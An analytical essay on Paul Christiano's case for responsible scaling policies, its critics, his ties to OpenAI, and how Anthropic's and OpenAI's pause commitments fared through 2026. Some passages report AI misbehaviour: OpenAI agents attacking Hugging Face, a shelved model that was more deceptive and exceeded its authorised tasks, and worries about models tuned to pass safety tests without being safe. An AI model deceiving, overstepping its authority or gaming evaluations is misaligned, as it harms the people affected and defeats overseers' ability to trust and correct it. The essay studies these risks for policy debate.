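Christiano and the commenter disagree partly because they were estimating different things. Christiano's figure applies only if very good policies exist and people carry them out well, and his main worry was that this wouldn't happen. If there is a 20% chance that both conditions are met, and the policies otherwise achieve nothing, the average risk is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82 of its original level, a reduction by a factor of about 1.2. Someone could therefore accept Christiano's tenfold claim and still expect little more from RSPs in practice than the commenter did.

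Habryka had a different reason for doubting that *f* would be small. Greenblatt thought that researchers could design tests that would show danger before the chance of disaster passed 1%. Habryka thought this might work for a model picked at random, but that a company under enormous financial pressure would keep adjusting its models until one passed, and that model might be good at passing the tests without being safe. Christiano's account of AI takeover starts from the same problem.

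The tenfold reduction also does not cover every risk Christiano feared. A commenter asked whether an RSP would also reduce the 15% risk of other irreversible mistakes that he had estimated in April 2023. He answered that he did not think an RSP could address it, and that very few AI policies would. His total estimate was 46%. If RSPs cut the other 31 points tenfold, to about 3, the total would fall to about 18%.

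## Was he too accommodating to the AI companies?

Critics accused Christiano of supporting a policy that was too weak, of sounding less worried in public than he was, and of being too close to the companies. Their complaint about the policy is the strongest. RSPs set no limit on the acceptable risk of catastrophe, so nobody could check whether they kept the risk low enough. The accusation that he hid his fears is weak. Six months before two critics called him silent, he had published an estimate of a 20% chance that most people would die. The effect of his ties to the companies is harder to judge, partly because he did not disclose until 2026 that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which restricted what former staff could say about the company.

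### How much risk is acceptable?

Simeon Campos, who posts as simeon_c (2023), had been working on AI standards for about ten months, alongside risk managers from fields such as cars and medical devices. In October 2023 he compared RSPs with how other dangerous industries manage risk, in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. A company in these industries first states how likely and how severe an accident it will accept. It then looks systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each danger, and reduces the risk until it is within that limit. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage to 1 in 10,000 per year, and the best existing plants achieve about 1 in a million.

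RSPs skip the first step. METR's example of a dangerous ability was a model that could help most people with a life-sciences degree develop a bioweapon about as well as a specialist could. Campos asked whether a model that could help only 10% of them would be acceptable. Nobody could answer, because METR had not said how likely a given number of deaths had to be before the risk was unacceptable. Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own outside the company, which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If a model did survive, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky.

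Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year, if developers had only the tests available in 2023. Several said more than 1%, and the highest answer was 5%. Campos suggested that "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name than "responsible scaling". A few acquaintances' guesses are poor evidence of the true risk, but they show that a policy called "responsible" could permit risks that some informed people consider this high. A 1% annual chance of extinction is a hundred times the chance of core damage that the nuclear regulator allows, and core damage may kill nobody. At 5% a year, the chance of extinction within three years would be about 14%.

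He also thought companies had no systematic way of finding dangers they weren't already testing for. The engineers at Chernobyl had not believed their accident was possible.

Campos's third main objection was to METR's exception for a developer that fears its rivals, which he called the "white knight clause". Any company could use it, because none sees itself as reckless. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would all say they had to stay at the frontier to solve alignment, while Meta and the French developer Mistral would say that open access prevents a few companies from gaining too much power. Campos was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker version, but thought no company should decide for itself whether to impose more catastrophic risk on everyone else.

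Defenders of RSPs often answered that these were first versions and would become stricter. Campos asked for an example of an industry where that had happened within five years. Aviation became much safer, but it took decades and many crashes. Campos also pointed out that METR's framework allowed for strong commitments while companies could make weak ones, so a weak policy might benefit from the framework's reputation.

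He proposed that an independent group of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts estimate the danger from an ASL-3 system and publish its methods and results. The group would ask questions such as these:

- How likely is it that China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran steals the model within a year?
- If one of them does, how likely is it that the model leaks further, or that someone uses it to build a bioweapon?
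- How likely is a catastrophic accident before the tests for ASL-4 trigger?

Campos wanted companies to call the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and to say in each one that they couldn't show it was sufficient. Each policy would also point to the regulation that the company thought would be sufficient.

Evan Hubinger replied that he found the post frustrating. He agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient and didn't think anyone disputed it. He thought the real disagreement was whether adopting them would make better regulation easier, which Campos had addressed in only one short paragraph. Campos argued there that governments would have too little time to replace weak rules before AI became very dangerous. Hubinger expected AI's growing economic importance to give governments many chances to revise the rules.

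Hubinger may have been right about politics, but he did not explain why a policy shouldn't include a numerical risk limit. A company can promise to pause its own development under stated conditions and also state the level of risk those conditions are meant to keep it below. Christiano's case for publishing the policies supports Campos, since Christiano wanted outsiders to have something specific to argue about, and "one in a thousand" is more specific than "unlikely". The best counterargument is that nobody can estimate such probabilities well, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued about extinction. Campos answered that the nuclear industry also had very little data on severe accidents in the 1970s, and that it became more careful by making estimates anyway and improving them.

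Christiano had invited this kind of criticism. He wrote in his October essay that he was excited to see people identify concrete ways in which RSPs failed to manage risk, because this could push developers to do better and give governments reasons to require more. He only asked critics to remember that having an RSP was much better than having none. One commenter, who had helped draft Anthropic's tests, worried that companies would learn to say as little as possible about safety if critics attacked only those that had published something. The commenter wanted critics, whenever they criticized a published policy, to name the companies without one and say that they were worse.

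### Would the policies replace a campaign for a pause?

A commenter on Christiano's essay feared that the public would hear "responsible scaling policy" and conclude that it was safe to keep building more capable AI. The commenter thought companies were taking huge risks because politicians hadn't bothered to coordinate. The commenter wanted people to say loudly and publicly that a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further, as Christiano had conceded.

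Someone else compared this to making every climate scientist say that ending capitalism would stop climate change, which wouldn't help the cause even if it were true. Others replied that people can say a policy would solve the problem without campaigning for it. They argued that if ARC and the companies never said they would ideally prefer a halt, people in government wouldn't know and would be less likely to consider one.

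Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of the research programme AI Safety Camp, accused the companies of "safety-washing", or using the language of safety to make dangerous work look acceptable. Ellen read Anthropic's policy as letting the company keep scaling unless its own staff and trustees considered the next model too likely to directly cause a catastrophe. Christiano hoped that governments would build on such policies. Ellen thought this would make things worse, because companies would lobby governments to adopt a framework the companies had designed for themselves, which is a form of regulatory capture. Ellen also feared that the policies would distract governments from the harm AI was already doing.

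In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. He argued that using political influence can build more of it, so people need not save it for the most important moment. US presidents who get one bill through Congress find it easier to pass the next, and he expected early commitments from companies to similarly help win stronger rules. Governments are good at dealing with industries where 80% of companies follow a standard and the rest ignore it. Companies also give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, so they are more willing to promise to stop at a later threshold than to stop immediately.

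A supporter of the 2023 open letter replied that its call for a six-month halt was a response to a race to build ever larger models without reasonable assurance that they were safe, and had not depended on any particular dangerous ability. The supporter wanted developers to stop until they could show an outside body that going further was safe, and accepted that this might never be possible. A company that pauses by itself until it judges the danger to be over still faces the competitive pressure that made it race. Work on standards and regulation had begun, as the letter had hoped, but it now had to keep up with technology whose development nobody had paused.

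Holden Karnofsky, who had also spent months promoting RSPs, conceded more to the critics than Hubinger did. He began his defence, also published in October 2023, by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if sufficiently advanced AI arrived relatively soon and development continued much as it was going. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would immediately stop investing in more capable general AI, the chips most useful for training it, and algorithms that would contribute significantly to it. Development would resume only when people knew how to take another step with negligible catastrophic risk, and would stop again before the next. He thought this might reasonably take decades.

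He worried that a campaign for this would produce something much weaker. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others, or governments might limit large training runs while chips and algorithms continued to improve. Progress could be extraordinarily fast once the limits ended. He still thought a US law against training runs larger than those behind existing models would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without international enforcement or any limit on chips, but that an executive order with patchy enforcement would be bad if the next administration was likely to reverse it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

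Karnofsky, one of the main promoters of RSPs, would therefore have welcomed a national halt to larger training runs, although he had not decided whether to campaign for any particular policy. He worried that people might mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition. Some of his readers thought he was underestimating the public, and one cited surveys suggesting considerable support for a strongly enforced global pause. Another doubted that this support would survive the job losses and stock market damage if a long halt to chip production effectively dismantled Nvidia.

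Karnofsky also answered the charge of regulatory capture. If the public wanted strong regulation, he expected governments to treat the companies' policies as a minimum. If it didn't, he thought getting companies to accept that some conditions would justify a pause would be a major gain. His answer leaves out the case where the public wants strong regulation but busy lawmakers copy the industry's version because it looks strong enough. Campos had warned of this. He expected companies to push for a weak version and thought lawmakers would struggle to tell it from a strong one, because the difference lay in technical details and nobody had put numbers on the risk.

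Christiano said that he had mostly advocated voluntary policies where the likely alternative was less action. One commenter suggested that whether people expected RSPs to turn out well would depend on whether they trusted the companies. Christiano disagreed. He didn't think outsiders were "rolling a die", because they could immediately start examining what a company did, explaining why it was inadequate, and pressing the company or the government for more.

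Another commenter thought Christiano was too quick to look for a compromise. The commenter told him that he was one of the most influential people on the subject, if not the most influential, and that a few conversations with him might radically change what officials believed. This objection is more specific to Christiano than any other objection to his strategy. If he begins with what officials already accept, he may never find out what else he could have persuaded them to accept.

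### Did he say less than he believed?

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* on 24 October 2023. They had talked about pauses with investors, politicians and AI safety researchers, and kept hearing the same reasoning. People thought it would be great if progress towards AGI stopped but considered this infeasible, so they supported something more modest and kept quiet about what they really wanted in order to be taken seriously.

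Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because it predictably leaves others with false beliefs. They also thought it was self-defeating, because when everyone who wants a halt keeps quiet, a halt looks like a fringe idea and the few people who ask for one suffer more for it. Politicians and others had told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them. They complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used his company's RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and that ARC had called its own proposal a "pragmatic middle ground". They considered Christiano most at fault, writing that "the loudest silence is from Paul Christiano". In their view, companies were using his RSPs to safety-wash scaling.

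They said that anyone who believed a saner world would stop all progress towards AGI could very easily prove them wrong by saying so in public. Christiano replied in the comments with a link to his October essay, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, which he had written the week before because several people had asked him to. In it he came close to making the statement they had described, saying he thought "the safest action in an ideal world would be pausing immediately" until people were better prepared. He told them he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often pointed out that the risk would be lower if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly, and he usually added that this would be costly, politically difficult and likely to require clearer evidence.

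Christiano had been open about the danger itself. Leahy and Alfour wanted people to admit to "more than a 10% chance we all die", and in April 2023 he had publicly put the chance of most people dying at 20%. Newspapers had made him sound even more pessimistic. His critics had a better case on the halt, because he wrote the essay only after people asked where he stood. But that doesn't show that he secretly agreed with them. Unlike Leahy and Alfour, he thought companies with a good enough plan could defensibly continue.

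Other readers objected to the word "lying". One argued that someone can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 because $15 is more achievable, and is dishonest only if they conceal the preference for $20. Another, who was friendly with many of the people under attack, said that many of them thought measures short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%. If so, they weren't hiding a belief that only an immediate halt would be enough. That reader thought that well-run RSPs, required by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5%, but conceded that ARC should have said its conclusion wasn't obvious. A third participant pointed out that ARC had called its plan pragmatic without comparing it with the alternatives, and that a practical plan is not pragmatic if it predictably leads to greater risk.

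*On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up by one of the two critics, defines lying as communicating "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. By this definition a person can lie by leaving something out, or by sincerely repeating the stock answers of a group that has stopped looking for the truth. The charge then no longer implies bad faith, but depends on what listeners ended up believing. Newspaper readers, at least, ended up thinking Christiano was more pessimistic than he was. Officials he advised in private may have formed a different impression, but there is no public evidence of what he told them.

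The accusation fits some other people better. A commenter who interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating a grant said many of them talked about AI-designed bioweapons because that concern was easier to defend, although they worried more about an AI takeover. The commenter did not call this lying, because they believed in both dangers. But established policy staff also discouraged newcomers who might embarrass them, and everyone ended up saying much the same thing.

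Participants also discussed a Senate hearing at which a senator asked Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, what risk AGI posed. Matheny answered "I don't know" and described some useful regulations. One participant thought this badly misrepresented his beliefs. Another thought it was an exaggeration to call "I don't know" a lie, and pointed out that the heads of the leading AI companies had publicly acknowledged the danger of extinction.

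### The agreement he signed when he left OpenAI

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement. According to her account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, it forbade former employees from ever criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke it, could lose all the equity they had earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

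OpenAI then wrote to each former employee that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the restrictions, according to a CNBC report that *OpenAI fallout* quotes. A later LessWrong post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed such agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported being released from them. It listed Christiano, who had just become head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, among the former employees now working on safety evaluations or AI policy. The post questioned whether people in that position could be trusted to evaluate or regulate AI effectively.

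Christiano did not say publicly whether he had signed the standard agreement until September 2026, when LessWrong readers asked him about it after he joined the board. He confirmed that he had, gave a timeline, and explained why he had never mentioned it, but he disagreed with one reader's source about the agreement's legal and practical effect. He also said that he held no OpenAI equity when he entered government and still held none. A reader who had worried that his silence made him less likely to blow the whistle found the explanation pretty reasonable.

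He was therefore bound by the agreement, or at least had reason to think he might be, when he wrote his main essays of 2022 and 2023. This doesn't show that it changed what he wrote. In October 2023 he called AI developers as a group unprepared for very powerful systems. He discussed only Anthropic's policy in detail, but no other developer had published one. But readers who noticed him going easy on OpenAI couldn't have known whether he was free to be more critical. If Piper described the terms correctly, he could not have told them about the agreement without breaking it.

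His ties also affect how much weight to give the people who agreed with him. Christiano relied on his impression that people with more policy experience broadly expected RSPs to help regulation. His most prominent defenders were Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, and Karnofsky, who was married to its president. Both disclosed this, and readers can judge their arguments. But if the experts Christiano consulted came from the same circle, their agreement was not independent confirmation.

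### The seat on OpenAI's board

Christiano's announcement in September 2026 reopened the argument. One AI safety researcher, who had also once been affiliated with OpenAI, resigned from Constellation, a Berkeley research centre where many people in the field work, because of Christiano's influence on its strategy. In a comment on Christiano's statement, the researcher wrote that AI companies had captured much of the safety community over the previous decade, and that the community couldn't reliably improve the world until it learned to deal with opponents, starting by speaking honestly about the companies. The researcher thought joining the board committed Christiano to not doing this. The researcher also said that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including both of them, to act with low integrity.

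Others thought the field could divide the work, with some thoughtful people joining powerful institutions and giving up their public voice while others stayed independent and said what they thought. Someone asked whether it wasn't crazy that people had to choose. Christiano had already written little in public while in government, so he may have had less of a voice to lose.

There is some evidence that he gave up some of his candor. Commenters on his statement understood that he had softened its tone because he was now a director. One mocked him for this, at a time when newspapers were reporting crimes by rogue AI systems and Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Another found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing. This commenter thought the softening was an ordinary compromise for a director and useful for readers to know about. He had denied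 hiding anything in 2023, but readers now had reason to assume that he was more worried than he sounded. In November he put the one-year risk of a takeover at about 10%, compared with 4% for irreversible loss of control in the statement, though two months of new evidence might also explain the difference.

Christiano said in the statement that he did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said he joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if the company "rises to the occasion". He thought that an acceptable level of risk would require domestic and international coordination, but that companies could do a lot by themselves in the meantime by improving their protective measures, slowing development where necessary, sharing evidence about the danger and working towards common standards. He was encouraged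 that the board and the company's leaders took the problem seriously. The OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions.

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. One of Christiano's readers already considered any technical job at OpenAI unethical, because the company would use the work to make its models more capable. But the reader thought a seat on the board was defensible, and trusted Christiano to resign and say why if it turned out not to be.

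How much Christiano can achieve depends on the powers of the Safety and Security Committee. One commenter quoted OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, which lets the committee require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. According to another commenter's summary, the Foundation owns about 26% of the company's shares but appoints all its directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation is less independent of the company than that power suggests, because nine people sit on both boards, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Only Christiano and Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

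That is a stronger power than some readers had expected. One of them was unsure whether it would work in practice, and another warned that a company can ignore its governance rules. A third pointed out that most of the extinction risk comes from training a model and running it inside the company, before any release. This objection is serious on Christiano's own account, because the intelligence explosion he fears could happen almost entirely within one developer, and a committee that could only block releases would act too late. The memorandum's reference to "mitigation measures" may allow the committee to act earlier, but the quoted passage does not specify whether it could stop a training run.

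A reader asked Christiano what would get done at OpenAI now that he had a seat there. In the statement he offered expertise and assistance but named no decision he hoped to change. By November he had named one publicly, saying that AI companies, of which OpenAI is one, should stop working on better training algorithms. He had asked outsiders to judge developers by behaviour they can verify, and whether OpenAI stops that work is a test of what he can achieve there.

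## Did the conditional commitments hold?

The conditional commitments mostly did not hold. Several developers adopted policies like the ones Christiano had promoted, and Anthropic's first major threshold did lead to stronger safeguards. But in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training whenever its protections fell behind. The clearest slowdowns later that year followed a security breach or a new decision by management, not a condition the company had published. Three states have written parts of these policies into law, mostly the parts about disclosure.

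### Who adopted such policies?

In September 2023, METR thought it was realistic to hope that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic describes both as broadly similar to its own policy and counts their adoption as one of that policy's successes.

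Also in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Each also promised to publish its approach before a summit in Paris the following February. Within eight months, much of the industry had committed, on paper, to Christiano's conditional pause.

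But each company chose its own thresholds, nobody could enforce the commitments, and several signatories had published nothing when the Paris summit opened. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did not sign. Christiano had correctly predicted in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary commitments would probably be neither universal nor adequately overseen.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

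In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not follow the safety procedures those models required. Except in an extreme emergency, this promise applied regardless of what its rivals were doing.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

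Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
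- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Neither situation looks likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). With rivals that close, Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that none would soon catch up. A single careless competitor is enough to cancel the other promise. If four competitors each had an independent 50% chance of being able to make the argument, the chance that all four could make it would be about 6%.

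Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Every company has that freedom, with or without a policy. Christiano wanted a commitment because outsiders can check whether a company keeps it.

The 2026 rewrite got the headlines, but Anthropic had been loosening the policy since 2024. Christiano had singled out four parts of the original for praise, and the changelog shows what became of them:

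| What Christiano praised in 2023 | What Anthropic did with it |
|---|---|
| Specific test results that would move the company to ASL-3 | In October 2024 it replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. A model that passes the old autonomy threshold now gets more testing, not automatic extra protection. |
| A concrete security goal for ASL-3 | It put the ASL-3 standard into force in May 2025. In the same month it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the goal. |
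| A rule that the company must define ASL-4 before training past ASL-3 | It dropped the rule in March 2025, about two months before activating ASL-3. |
| Demanding early guidance for ASL-4, including a positive case for safety | It left the higher levels largely undefined. In February 2026 it moved its most demanding requirements into its recommendations for the industry. |

Anthropic had reasons for each change, and some are good. Its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance, and dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. It thought theft by insiders mattered little for the ASL-3 weapons risk, because many people could misuse a model through a jailbreak (a trick that gets around its safeguards) without stealing it.

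Anthropic made other changes after lapses. In a review of the policy's first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and in one area had not designed the tests to trigger as early as the policy required. It judged that these lapses had not made its models much less safe. It then doubled the time allowed between tests to six months and dropped the numerical safety margin, because nobody could yet estimate that margin reliably. Critics had asked whether the first policies would get stricter with experience. These changes made the rules more flexible, though longer intervals may well produce better tests.

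The policy did become stricter about disclosure, an area where Christiano had wanted more independent oversight. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and show the full version to at least 200 employees. If the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, an outside expert with no financial interest in the company must review the full version and publish an assessment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewers and can demand a review at other times. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

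Outside pressure and experience improved Anthropic's policy by letting outsiders learn far more about its models than they could in 2023. But outsiders can now hold the company to far less than they could then, and that kind of accountability mattered most to Christiano's argument.

### Were the reasons for the rewrite good ones?

Anthropic said its tests were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. More powerful models are available before such studies finish.

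This undermined one of the main hopes behind the policy. Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. But Anthropic wasn't sure whether a model had crossed one, so it could make only a weak case to others. METR had warned in 2023 that reliable tests might be impossible to build.

Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competition and growth over safety, and said that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

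That last reason is the hardest to reconcile with the 2023 policy, which required Anthropic to pause until it could build the protection a model needed. Anthropic knew then that higher levels might require research breakthroughs, and wrote that the scheme therefore implied a commitment to pause. It later cited the situation this commitment was meant to cover as a reason to rewrite it.

Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This is a serious argument, and METR had allowed for it from the start by including an exception for developers with reckless rivals.

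The new policy has a similar arrangement. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers already impose much of the risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The company must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic's 2023 exception was narrower than METR's, but by 2026 much of that difference had disappeared. When Anthropic gave up the promise, it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so no rival had yet forced the change.

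Holden Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day. He argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He was right that the board could change the policy, which Christiano had criticised in 2023. But his claim about the warnings is generous to the first version, whose emergency exception would not have applied just because ordinary competitors lacked a similar policy.

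Karnofsky expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", and they were. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

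The timing partly supports the critics. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic openly said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. The dates are consistent with a company being honest about promises it expected to be unable to keep, and also with one leaving an agreement shortly before it would have become a burden.

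Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their safeguards depend partly on their rivals. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and said it would publicly acknowledge any change. Christiano had hoped that published policies would make reckless companies easier to criticise, but these three leading developers instead published policies in which other companies' behaviour is a possible reason to do less.

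### Did a policy ever stop anything?

The activation of ASL-3 is the clearest success. In 2023 Anthropic expected its requirements to matter within a year or two, and it activated them 20 months later. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the policy. These are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also says some other companies have since introduced similar methods.

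A written condition caused this. It did not cause a pause, but Christiano never wanted pauses for their own sake. He argued that a published condition would make it urgent to add the missing protection, and Anthropic says it did. The evidence comes from the company, which also says the costs were reasonable. The episode therefore can't show what Anthropic would have done if compliance had been expensive.

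Christiano had also estimated a well over 90% chance that the ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. Anthropic did move to ASL-3 before any such catastrophe, as he forecast. But by then it had replaced the specific tests he was judging, and it moved as a precaution, without being certain that a model had crossed the threshold. The outcome therefore doesn't show that those tests were good.

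OpenAI paused model training in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach had forced the pause. Christiano's policies were meant to use a test to stop development before anything went wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, made a similar complaint about that summer's temporary slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

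In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

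OpenAI's decision to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. The company said it was applying a standard, which suggests that managers did not simply invent a reason. But outsiders could not read an internal standard beforehand and hold the company to it. The 2023 policies also required stronger protection when a model became able to do something dangerous, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. In 2023 Evan Hubinger thought that researchers could not yet test for this, so the decision may reflect progress that the first policies left room for. It stopped only the release, not training or internal use.

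### Anthropic meets its own threshold

Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to become capable of replacing all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration likely. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the year's progress is a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress,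 a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that speeding up research is not enough if overall progress stays the same. Suppose that progress would have slowed from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3 without AI's help, but AI kept it at 9. AI would have doubled the rate, since two years of progress at a factor of 3 make a factor of 9, but Anthropic would not count this because progress would be no faster than before. The company admitted that the threshold had proved difficult to define.

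It was also difficult to apply. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had read the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, according to Zinner. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. With the threshold fixed at two, whether Anthropic had crossed it could depend on a difference of 0.03, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements.

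In November Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. That was a sensible use of the rule, because benchmark results describe research that has already happened, and the company had admitted in an earlier amendment that it noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

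The written condition worked in the sense that Anthropic examined it and said it had been met. The company did not then pause. Its plan for this threshold consists of ambitious security research, full records of AI development that AI searches for signs of trouble, systematic alignment tests, better internal attempts to break the company's safeguards, and reports that outsiders review. Anthropic had already finished part of this plan. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of target.

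In 2023 METR suggested that AI able to automate AI research might call for an indefinite pause. Anthropic's threshold is lower than full automation, and the company does not think its newest model is close to replacing its researchers. Still, automated AI research was the danger that most worried Christiano by 2026, and reaching Anthropic's threshold for it committed the company to more security work and more reports.

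### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. If the company is not satisfied by January, it will wait longer.

The delay closely resembles the conditional pause that Christiano described in 2023, but no published condition required it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full the paragraph in which Amodei writes that the company "recently decided" to require a higher standard than it had met. He does not mention the threshold from three weeks earlier, and says that no incident prompted the decision.

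Because the standard was new and unpublished, outsiders can't tell what Anthropic has to achieve before it resumes. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a trick because Amodei had made the claim so publicly. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a real sacrifice. The delay apparently did not frighten investors. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% that day, though a one-day rise can have many causes.

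The effect on dangerous capabilities is probably small. The AI Futures Project estimated it at two to three days, about 5–7% of a six-week delay, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thought the model behind this estimate slightly understated the effect. He expected a larger effect from another step Amodei announced, an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to improve its successors. Lifland's group estimated that keeping this up throughout takeoff would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four.

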